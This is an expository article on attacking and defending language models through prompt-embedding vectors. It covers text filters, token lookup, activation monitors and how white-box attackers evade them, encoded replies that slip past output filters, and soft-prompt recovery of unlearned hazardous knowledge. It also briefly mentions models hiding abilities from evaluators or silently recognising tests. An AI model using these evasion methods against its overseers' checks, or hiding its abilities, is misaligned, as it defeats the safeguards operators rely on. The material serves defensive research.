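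Changing the wording and manner of synthetic speech may be a better way to attack a hidden model than making small changes to the sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) took this approach and did better than an earlier attack that altered the sound signal directly, with gains of 5–11% on GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. A persuasive tone of voice probably transfers between models for the same reason persuasive text does, because any model that understands speech can recognize it.

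Outsiders can also tamper with vectors without sending any. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Embedding Poisoning*, using altered model files that change the embeddings after any check on the text.

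## What can a filter check when there is no text to read?

Operators can put a filter between the user and the model to block harmful requests. Most such filters read text, but a request sent as vectors contains none. The operator has to recover text from the vectors, measure the vectors themselves, monitor the model's internal values, or wait and check the reply.

### How a text filter works

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a small filter in detail. It first searches the prompt for disguised text. If it finds a passage in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, it decodes the passage. A compact language model with 33 million parameters then turns the whole prompt into one vector of 384 coordinates, by averaging its vectors for the individual tokens and scaling the result to length one. Finally, a classifier estimates the probability that the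 prompt is harmful. In its simplest form, the classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w · x + b

where x is the prompt's vector, and w and b come from training on labelled prompts. The filter blocks a prompt if p is at least 0.25, which means a score z of about −1.1 or more.

The filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 37.6 milliseconds per request. Llama Guard 2, which runs a full language model to classify each prompt, took 255 milliseconds. Catching one family of jailbreaks, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking template, required a much lower threshold of 0.03, which also blocks more harmless prompts.

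Ahmed and colleagues decode Base64 before classifying requests, because encoded requests otherwise look harmless to the classifier even though the model behind the filter may understand them. A filter is only useful if it reads the same request as the model. When a user sends prompt embeddings, there is no text for the filter to read. The filter uses vectors internally, but it can't use the ones the user sent because they belong to a different model's space, which has 4,096 coordinates per token in a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

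NVIDIA's Dynamo server ignores the text in a request that also contains vectors, so a filter that checks only the text field could approve the request based on harmless text that the model never receives.

### Looking the vectors up

An unaltered prompt embedding is a stack of rows from the embedding matrix. The server has that matrix, so it can match each vector to the identical row and recover its token. In the toy vocabulary, (5, 1) followed by (1, 1) decodes to *dog cat*. If every vector has a match, the server can run an ordinary filter on the decoded text. If any vector has no match, the server can reject the request or round that vector to the nearest token.

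The check takes little computation. With an index of the rows, finding an exact match takes almost no time. Even comparing a vector with all 50,257 of GPT-J's tokens takes about 206 million multiplications, roughly 3% of the work the model does for each token. Number formats cause little trouble, because a 32-bit number can hold any 16-bit value exactly. If the sender's copy of the table was rounded differently, its vectors might differ slightly from the server's rows, so the server may need to allow for small errors. It should then replace each accepted vector with the exact row, so that attackers can't exploit this tolerance.

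Some rows should not count as matches, including those the tokenizer never selects and those for control markers, such as the one that opens the operator's turn, which servers often stop users from inserting by typing. The server should also run the decoded text through the tokenizer again, because a sender could spell *cat* with three single-letter tokens where the tokenizer would use one. The model then receives exactly what it would have received if the user had typed the text, which stops vector attacks but not jailbreaks written in text.

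Rounding is more lenient than refusing, and it ruined the attack vectors that Schwinn and colleagues had trained. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can account for it during the search. Easley and Farquhar (2025) tested attacks with and without rounding on the released version of Gemma 2 9B in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a paper mainly about a new kind of safety training. Unrounded vectors succeeded on 95.3% of harmful requests. A search that rounded to real tokens at every step, using the method of Wen and colleagues, succeeded on 57.1%. The comparison is loose because the rounded attack added text to the request, had up to ten tries and was judged by humans, while the unrounded attack altered the request's own vectors and was judged by an AI.

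Rounding turns a vector attack into a text attack. The attack can still succeed fairly often, but a text filter can now read it. Reflex-Guard, for example, caught every test prompt that ended in a nonsense string from a different search method.

A refusal is probably better for honest users than rounding. Someone who sends a soft prompt for a legitimate task would get an error message, whereas rounding would silently replace it with tokens that may do something else or nothing.

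### What honest users would lose

Either version of the check would rule out most of the uses that server makers advertise. Customers could no longer send soft prompts they had trained, blends of tokens, or vectors from an image encoder, a search tool or a specialised embedding model. They could still send ordinary text as vectors, but they would have little reason to. A vector of 4,096 coordinates at 32 bits takes up 16,384 bytes, while the matching token number fits in four. Computing the vectors in advance saves almost no computation, since looking up rows is one of the least demanding steps in running the model. An operator who wants to enforce exact lookup might as well switch prompt embeddings off and accept token numbers.

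As a compromise, the operator could store approved soft prompts on the server and let users select them by name. But someone has to decide which ones to approve, and the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors are a poor guide to what it does.

Exact lookup doesn't help with pictures and sound. Even harmless ones produce vectors that match no token, so a filter that refused every such vector would refuse every picture.

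### Does sending vectors hide the text?

If prompt embeddings are unaltered and the server has the model's embedding matrix, the server's owner can recover the user's exact tokens, in order, with the same lookup that lets a filter read the prompt. NVIDIA presents prompt embeddings as a "secure alternative" to text because users can convert sensitive data to vectors before it reaches the server, but in this case the conversion doesn't hide the data from the server's owner. NVIDIA's own example uses Llama 3.1 8B, whose matrix is available for download, so anyone else who obtained the request could decode it too. The vectors do keep plain text out of the server's logs, which might prevent an employee from reading it by accident.

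Adding random noise to the vectors would not make the text private either. Noise large enough to erase a word's meaning for GPT-J should still leave the vector closest to that word's token, so the server's owner could identify the word at noise levels well beyond those that make it useless to the model. Noise also doesn't hide the reply, which the server writes in ordinary text and which often reveals the question.

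The idea that vectors hide text may come from sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text, like the one Reflex-Guard computes, and search engines use such vectors to find texts with similar meanings. They are harder to decode because no table lists every possible sentence, so anyone who wants the text back has to reconstruct it.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, measured how often text can be recovered from its embedding. They used an existing method in which one trained model guesses the text from the vector. A second model then compares the guess's embedding with the original vector and revises the guess, up to five times. The table shows how often the result matched the original text exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at either end. Each figure comes from 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters.

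| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health questions may have been easier because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Wrong guesses at ordinary prose were usually close to the original, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often they preserved names or numbers. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. Decoding a prompt embedding requires no training and recovers all the text, whatever its length.

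### Measuring the distance to the nearest token

An operator who wants to allow soft prompts might accept any vector that is reasonably close to a token. In the toy vocabulary, a maximum distance of 1 gives these results:

| Vector | Distance to nearest token | Exact lookup | Distance check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 1) | 0 | Decodes it to *dog* | Accepts |
| (4.9, 1.1) | 0.14 | Refuses | Accepts |
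| (2, 2) | 1.41 | Refuses | Refuses |
| (5, 5) | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |

A distance check catches crude inputs. The random vectors in NVIDIA's Dynamo example have a length of about 64, which is about 30 times that of GPT-J's token vectors, so almost any distance limit would exclude them.

Attack vectors can closely resemble the embeddings of real text. Easley and Farquhar started from the embeddings of a harmful request and adjusted them until the model began to answer it. They then compared the successful vectors with the starting ones by length and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They describe both measures as "very close to 1" and conclude that limiting them would give little control over the strength of an attack.

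For two vectors of equal length ℓ and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

ℓ × √(2(1 − c))

With GPT-J's typical length of 2 and a similarity of 0.99, the distance is 0.28. That is a fifth of the usual 1.42 between two tokens, so a limit of half the distance between tokens would let the vector through. (Cosine similarities can be misleading here. GPT-J's token vectors share a large common component, so even two unrelated tokens have a similarity of about 0.75.)

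Such small changes can be effective because the search chooses their direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a small step in the best direction changes the loss about √4,096 = 64 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Limiting how many coordinates can change doesn't solve the problem either. Easley and Farquhar let their attack alter only 112 of the 3,584 coordinates in each of Gemma 2 9B's input vectors, and it still succeeded at least about half the time against models without their new training.

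A stricter limit on distance would catch these vectors, but it would also exclude useful soft prompts. Ordinary text needs no allowance beyond rounding errors. Any larger allowance is there to admit vectors that someone has optimised, and distance alone doesn't show what they were optimised for.

The small distances give the operator another way to catch this attack. If the vectors have hardly moved from the embeddings of a harmful request, their nearest tokens probably still spell out that request. An operator could therefore decode every prompt to its nearest tokens and run a text filter on the result, even if the model then receives the original vectors. This is not a general solution, because Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts whose nearest words formed an unrelated instruction, and an attacker could also start from the embeddings of an innocent question.

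### Watching the model's internal values

Text, pictures and soft prompts all pass through the same layers of the network. A monitor can read the values these layers produce, called activations, whatever form the request took.

Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, built such a monitor for small models. Before the model writes anything, the monitor takes one layer's activation at the last position of the prompt and classifies it as harmless or malicious. If the monitor labels it malicious, the server refuses. This needs no extra run of the model. Mia and colleagues tested nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat, and the attack success rate was 0% for eight and 0.74% for the ninth.

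These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. Its training data included examples of the same nine kinds of jailbreak, although the test requests came from another collection. Two of the nine also rarely worked on Llama 2 even without the monitor, succeeding in at most 0.2% of cases in a separate test. All nine kinds consist of text, so the results don't show how the monitor would handle off-vocabulary vectors.

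The classifier's formula gives some reason for concern. It compares a new activation h with stored examples h₁, h₂ and so on from training:

score = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ ‖h − hᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, while b, γ and the weights αᵢ are fixed after training. A positive score means malicious. Each example's influence shrinks rapidly with its distance from h. If h is far enough from all the examples, the sum is nearly zero and the score is about b. The monitor would therefore classify all such inputs the same way, regardless of their content.

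Attack vectors might not produce very unusual activations, especially if they stay close to real tokens. However, Mia and colleagues found that optimised text jailbreaks moved activations further from those of harmless prompts than plainly worded harmful requests did. If vector attacks have the same effect, they may be easy to detect. A fair test would also include soft prompts trained for harmless tasks, since a monitor that flags every unusual vector does no more than exact lookup and takes more compute.

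Other monitors use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that such probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as separate classifier models when both refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In one example, a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs 8 billion. The tests used a fixed collection of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so no attacker was adapting to the probe.

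An attacker with the right access can adapt to a monitor that reads activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary text jailbreaks with a 1% false-alarm rate, but its main result was that attackers could get past such monitors. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) also describes white-box attacks as a reliable way to hide unsafe activations. An operator can make this harder by keeping the monitor secret, even if the model's weights are public, but an attacker could train a similar monitor on the same activations and practise against it.

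Some newer tools translate activations into sentences, which would again give a filter text to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

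In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need for monitors that inspect activations directly. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But catching unwritten reasoning differs from inspecting a strange input. A translation of the activations from an off-vocabulary vector could be fluent but wrong, as GPT-J's definitions of random points often seemed to be.

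### Reading the reply

An output filter avoids most of these difficulties. The reply to a strange vector is still ordinary text, so a filter designed for replies to text prompts works unchanged. If an attack vector makes the model write instructions for a weapon, the filter can stop them before they reach the user, regardless of how the attack worked.

A filter loses some context when the question arrives as vectors, because it can read only the reply. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluate a reply together with the request, since the same sentence can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. A list of temperatures and times, for example, could be part of a bread recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous. Decoding the question to its nearest tokens may help, but an attacker can make that text misleading.

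An attacker can also try to disguise the reply by getting the model to encode it. Reflex-Guard has to decode Base64 before it can classify a prompt correctly, and an output filter has the same problem with an encoded reply. Text jailbreaks can ask for encoded replies too, but an attacker who feeds in vectors can optimise them directly to produce one. The model still has to be able to write a useful answer in that encoding.

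The operator must also run the filter before the reply has any effect. This is easy in a chat, where the server can hold back the text. If the model is an agent that can send emails or run programs, the filter has to check each action before the software carries it out.

All of these checks depend on the operator controlling the server. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the filters and monitors, so any protection has to be in the weights.

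## What do vector inputs reveal that text prompts miss?

Even if a hundred text prompts fail to get a harmful answer from a model, another may succeed. Searching over input vectors is a tougher test, and researchers have used it to recover knowledge supposedly removed from a model. But a trained vector can also supply the answer itself, so a success needs careful checking to determine whether the answer came from the model or the vector.

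### Searching a larger space

Every text prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so the best vectors must work at least as well as the best text of the same length:

lowest loss over all vectors ≤ lowest loss over all texts

If even the best sequence of ten vectors leaves the loss high, no ten-token prompt can do better. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare such tests to designing buildings for several times the load they will carry. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, adds that a capable model might hide an ability from people who only see its replies. Hiding it from a gradient search is much harder, because the search works on the model's internal computation, as training did.

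The inequality applies to the best possible vectors, which a real search may not find. In Dubey and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, trained vectors succeeded less often than plain requests, so a tester who relied on the vectors would have thought the model safer than it was. A failure with ten vectors also doesn't rule out success with a conversation of several thousand tokens. The search also needs a suitable target. Most attacks try to make the model begin its reply agreeably, but a model might give the harmful answer after some other opening.

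Testers can check their search on a model that certainly has the knowledge. One of the six unlearning methods that *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) attacks with text prompts would suit this check. The method suppresses knowledge with a trained soft prompt and doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains everything it did before. If a search can't recover the knowledge from this model, its failure on other models is only weak evidence that they lack the knowledge.

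### Harry Potter, forgotten and remembered

In 2023, researchers released a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues tested it on 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. They trained vectors to make the model begin its reply with words of agreement that did not contain the answer. They checked the replies 100 times while training the vectors and counted a question as answered if any reply contained the right keyword.

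| Model and method | Questions answered |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model with one trained vector | 25.5% |
| The same, also reading the inner layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, vectors and sampling combined | 38.2% |

The 30.9% score is close to the original model's, but it depends on converting the internal values of every layer into text, which gave the attack extra chances at each question. With the model's normal output, the best vector recovered slightly less than repeated sampling did.

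When the vector produced the intended opening, 9.7% of the replies were correct, compared with 3.6% of the random samples. The correct random samples must have come from a minority of questions, because 100 samples per question produced a correct answer for only 27.8% of the questions. A uniform 3.6% success rate would have produced one for nearly all of them. Within that minority, the model was right about 13% of the time.

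The sampling result shows that text prompts could reach most of this knowledge. Asking each question once missed it, but anyone who kept asking could have recovered nearly as much as the attack did. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the same model revealed the forgotten material when they reworded the questions by hand and used a chat format.

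The comparison with the original model is also uneven, because that model had only one try per question. The combined attack scored 38.2%, higher than the original model, although unlearning can't have added knowledge. A fair comparison would give the original model 100 tries too.

Schwinn and colleagues' second test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama 2 7B on the answers, then used two methods to make it forget 1% of them. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. The two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with trained vectors. However, each attack score is the best from many replies, and there was no sampling baseline this time. A reply can also share words with the correct answer without containing the fact the question asked for.

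### Did the vector teach the answer?

Chen and colleagues argue that such tests can't show whether a model has forgotten anything. They trained vectors to make models write the exact TOFU answers, and measured how many vectors an answer needed on average.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

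Llama 2 is older than TOFU, so the version not trained on TOFU can't have known anything about the invented authors. Vectors could still make it produce the answers about as easily as the model that had learned them. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough for every answer on every model. A single vector could also produce 150 random characters, as expected from the amount of text a vector can store.

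This is strong evidence against training a vector on the answer and treating its appearance as proof of hidden knowledge. It is weaker evidence against Schwinn and colleagues, who trained their vectors only on agreeable openings. A vector has room for the name of Harry's godfather, but an opening without that name gives the search nowhere to learn it from. Their best vector also did nearly as well on new questions. After training on a quarter of the questions, it recovered 28.6% of the rest, or 12 out of 42. (Training on half the questions gave only 17.9%, or 5 out of 28, so the exact figures are shaky.)

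Testing on new questions is a useful control, but training can still give a vector information about them. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained vectors to make BERT complete facts of a particular type, such as where people were born, and tested them on other facts of the same type. Accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts. BERT seemed to know many more facts than anyone had shown.

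Zhong and colleagues then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers. This erased the facts the network had learned, but trained vectors still got it to produce some correct answers, because the facts followed patterns that the vectors could pick up. In one category, for example, the correct continent was Antarctica 72% of the time. Even without BERT, a simple statistical model could learn that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

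To separate these effects, Zhong and colleagues called a fact "easy" if the statistical model or a retrained random network could predict it from the training examples, and "hard" otherwise. The trained vectors got 75.6% of the easy facts right, 34 points more than the handwritten prompts, and 33.0% of the hard facts, about 9 points more. So the vectors probably drew some extra knowledge out of BERT, but much less than the headline figure suggests. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still called it unclear how much new knowledge optimised prompts leak into a model.

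TOFU has patterns of this kind as well. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. The model then did significantly better on questions it had not trained on. Schwinn and colleagues' vectors also scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on new TOFU questions, but those scores are hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never learned the material.

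### How much a text prompt can give away

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to optimised text. An earlier attack had used a 100-token prefix to restore an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge with almost 1,300 four-option questions. They compared the information needed for those answers with the amount the prefix could hold:

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

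prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix therefore had enough room for the answers. But the attackers found it using fewer than ten questions, so it probably couldn't have contained the answers to the other questions.

Feng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to find a prefix for this trained model. When they put the prefix before questions to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prefix may instead have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions.

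Other results from Feng and colleagues make this second explanation plausible. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they judged the text of its answer. An attack may therefore restore a model's ability to pick the right letter without restoring its ability to explain anything dangerous. They recommend testing several answer formats and setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

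### Changing the weights instead

Che and colleagues tested how well the success of stronger attacks predicts the success of weaker ones. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, saved versions at different stages, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They ran five text attacks and six that changed the models' internal values or weights. One of the six altered the input vectors of a fixed introductory sentence, within a limited distance. Every attack had to work across many questions, so it could not simply force one answer.

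The original model answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, and the strongest text attack raised this to between 27% and 39%. Attacks that changed the model's internal values or weights raised it to at least 57% for seven of the eight methods. With circuit breaking, for example, the score rose from 26% to 28% under text attacks and to 66% under the best attack on internal values or weights. The eighth method's score reached only 36%, but that method had badly damaged the model's general abilities.

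Fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 models, it also matched or beat an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers had no access to. Some of the fine-tuning used only harmless biology texts, and a single training step on 64 of these texts raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text is unlikely to have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge had probably survived. But Feng and colleagues' warning about letters still applies. In their tests, fine-tuning largely restored unlearned models' choice of letters but not their scores based on the probabilities of the full answers.

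The evidence for vectors is weaker. The success of vector attacks tended to rise and fall with that of the five text attacks, but Che and colleagues found a clear correlation with the institute's attack only for two other methods, removing the least important weights and fine-tuning on general text. So a developer who wants a cautious estimate of what text could extract should probably fine-tune the model as well.

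### Counting the vectors

Nordby proposes a measure of how easily an input can bring out a behaviour. The conditional distance is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that gets the loss down to a chosen threshold:

C = smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

Here L(n) is the loss with n trained vectors, and T is the threshold. If there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for saturation, the point where adding another vector barely lowers the loss. A behaviour that needs one vector is close to what the model already does, while one that needs hundreds is unlikely to appear by chance.

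Nordby tested this on small Pythia models, using data not used to train the vectors. The chess results below are for the 160-million-parameter model, and the others are for the 410-million-parameter model. Lower losses are better.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a one-token text | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token text | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
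| Skip eight tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Vectors clearly make it easy to get the model to repeat text, but no number of them gets it to skip ahead. The last row checks for hidden ability, and vectors produced no large improvement there. Such an improvement would have suggested that the model had been performing below its ability, because its original training had already optimised it to predict ordinary text.

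The loss on chess kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it was 0.91, but the model still struggled to write valid moves. Nordby suspects that the model had no real chess ability and that the vectors mostly helped it with superficial features such as notation. A falling loss can look like progress towards an ability the model doesn't have.

In another test, Nordby used vectors to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. On ordinary text, the chat version's loss was 0.025 higher than the pre-chat version's. Adding 64 trained vectors to each narrowed the gap to 0.009. With its vectors, the chat version still held dialogues but became far more likely to comply with questionable requests, although Nordby had trained the vectors only on general text.

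The measured distance depends on the quality of the search. On the path-finding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, and with 16 vectors a five-token text was harder to repeat than a nine-token one. These results probably don't reflect properties of the model, and Nordby attributes them to short or unstable training. For path-finding and chess, a small trained network also adjusted the vectors to each example, for instance to the chess players' ratings. The number of vectors therefore understates how much the search could adjust.

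Conditional distance is also uninformative for a single text. Chen and colleagues' results show that a few vectors can produce nearly any short answer, whether or not the model knows it. The measure makes more sense when the same vectors have to work on many inputs they were not trained on, as in Nordby's experiments.

### Knowing the answer and writing it properly

Vectors can also correct a test that underestimates a model because of how it writes its answers. Many benchmarks accept an answer only in a fixed format, but base models often reach the right answer and write it differently or fail to stop. In an example from Erkan's blog post for the company Aleph Alpha, a base model correctly works out that someone has 16 seashells. It then repeats the question and gives wrong answers, so it gets no credit.

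In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) trained ten vectors on about 640 examples from a benchmark's training set, then used them on its test questions. This took about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested seven models on seven datasets, measuring knowledge accuracy (right answers in any format) separately from format-following accuracy (properly formatted answers, right or wrong).

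Format-following rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that such brief training didn't teach the models the subject. It also means that the vectors brought out no knowledge that lenient grading would have missed. For open-ended questions, another language model did this grading by checking whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

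The method also helps developers predict which base model will be best after full training. In one case, ordinary prompting gave a ranking that needed about 11 swaps of neighbouring models to match the ranking after full training. If that ranking covered all seven models, a random order would do about as well, needing 10.5 swaps on average. Rankings based on soft prompts were more reliable.

A model may score low on a safety test because of the answer format. A base model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may already have that knowledge and only need to learn how to answer in the required format.

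### Which controls each study used

Four controls help testers tell whether the vectors drew out knowledge the model already had or supplied the answer themselves. Testers can use new questions, train the vectors towards texts that don't contain the answer, keep the number of vectors small, and run the same attack on a model that never learned the material.

| Study | New questions | Training texts without answers | Vectors | Model that never learned it |
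| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwinn and colleagues | In some tests | Yes | 1–20 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | About 3 on average | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes | No | 5–10 in the main versions | Yes, with random weights |
| Che and colleagues | Yes | No | One short sentence | No |
| Nordby | Yes | No | 1–1,024 | No |
| Erkan and colleagues | Yes | No | 10 | No |

None of the six used all four. The missing experiment would be fairly easy with TOFU, because any model older than the dataset can serve as the one that never learned it. Testers could train one vector on agreeable openings, try it on new questions, and give each model the same number of attempts. The share of the forgotten knowledge that the attack recovers would then be

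(U − N) / (O − N)

where U, N and O are the scores of the unlearned model, the model that never learned the material and the original model, all under the same attack. If they scored 30%, 20% and 40%, the attack would have recovered half the knowledge. If the model that never learned the material also scored 30%, it would have recovered none.

A fair comparison needs an equal number of attempts, because even a model that guesses at random on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

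*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, includes several of these controls. Its testers learn one change to the pixels on some questions and try it on others. They count only the correct forgotten answer as a success, not mere agreement, and they also test matched questions about material the model was supposed to keep. Text attacks also need controls. In *REBEL* (2026), a language model that can see the forgotten answer rewrites questions to get that answer out of another model. Its prompts might give the answer away, so testers need to check them for hints.

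### When the alarm is false

Even with every control in place, getting past a refusal with vectors doesn't prove that text can do the same. The toy model would fail a vector test because it doesn't refuse at (5, 5), even though it refuses at *cat*, *dog* and *fish*, the only words a user can type.

Real models can respond to vectors in ways that are hard to reproduce with words. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a model reason about maths like a stronger teacher model. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, mainly by making the weaker model question and check its results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1%. Other text might work, since the researchers tried only a few instructions and didn't search for better ones. Nordby thinks a text prompt with a similar effect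 often exists, but didn't test this.

A false alarm could lead a developer to delay a harmless release, or to train so hard against an imaginary weakness that the model gets worse at useful tasks. For a text-only service, testers should therefore treat a success with vectors as a reason to search harder for a text that has the same effect. Finding one confirms the danger, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because text searches often miss prompts that exist, as Carlini and colleagues found with GPT-2.

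An attacker can feed the vectors directly to an open-weight model or to a server that accepts prompt embeddings, so the alarm there isn't false in this sense.

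## Can a model be trained to withstand these inputs?

One way to build a defence into the weights is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. This has made models much harder to jailbreak with text, though they also refuse more harmless requests. It has worked less well against vectors. Researchers have jailbroken the trained models too, using well-run searches with no limits on which vectors they could try.

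### Attack and defence in one loop

Continuous adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step takes the embeddings of a harmful request and searches for a small change that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer step adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses the altered request. As a formula, the goal is

min_θ average_x [ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ) ]

Here x is the stack of vectors for one harmful request, δ is the change, and δᵢ is the part of the change that applies to the i-th vector. No δᵢ may be longer than ε. The loss measures how badly a model with weights θ behaves:

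L_θ(x + δ) = log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

In the toy model that always refuses at *cat*, *dog* and *fish*, if ε is 1, the inner step starts from *dog* at (5, 1) and finds (5, 2), where the probability of refusal is only 0.75. The outer step raises that probability. Some other point near *dog* may then have the lowest probability of refusal, and the next inner step looks for that point.

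The limit ε matters because a large enough change can erase the request and put anything in its place. With ε at 4, an altered *dog* could land as far away as *cat*. If *cat* were a harmless word, training could push the model towards refusing that too. A small limit keeps the altered request close to the original, but training then misses inputs farther away. The toy model never refuses at (5, 5), and training with ε at 1 never includes that point because it is 4 away from both *dog* and *fish*.

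### Practising on vectors instead of text

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced this method for chatbots, mainly to save computing power. R2D2, an earlier method from the HarmBench team, trained a model on text attacks and needed 2,570 passes through the network to produce one training example, compared with 20 for a vector attack.

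R2D2 used about 166 million passes over the whole training run, while the two versions of Xhonneux and colleagues' method used 234,000 and 553,000. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving, which matches the second version. By their totals, the first saved about 708-fold. Each practice example took 128 times less computation to make, and the rest of the saving came from using fewer examples.

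The first version also trains on ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The second version doesn't need them, because its loss penalises large departures from the original model. The table shows results for the first version, in per cent, before and after training. In a suffix search, the attacker looks for a string of tokens to add to the request. In a rewriting attack, another language model rephrases the request until the attack succeeds.

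| Model | Suffix search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

Training on vectors therefore helped a lot against suffixes and much less against rewriting. Each figure comes from 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. A control run supports the idea that the attacks themselves made the difference. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the second version without the inner step, the number of requests on which the suffix search succeeded changed by at most one.

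They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted vectors and how well they resisted suffixes. Their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of just four models, so this is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

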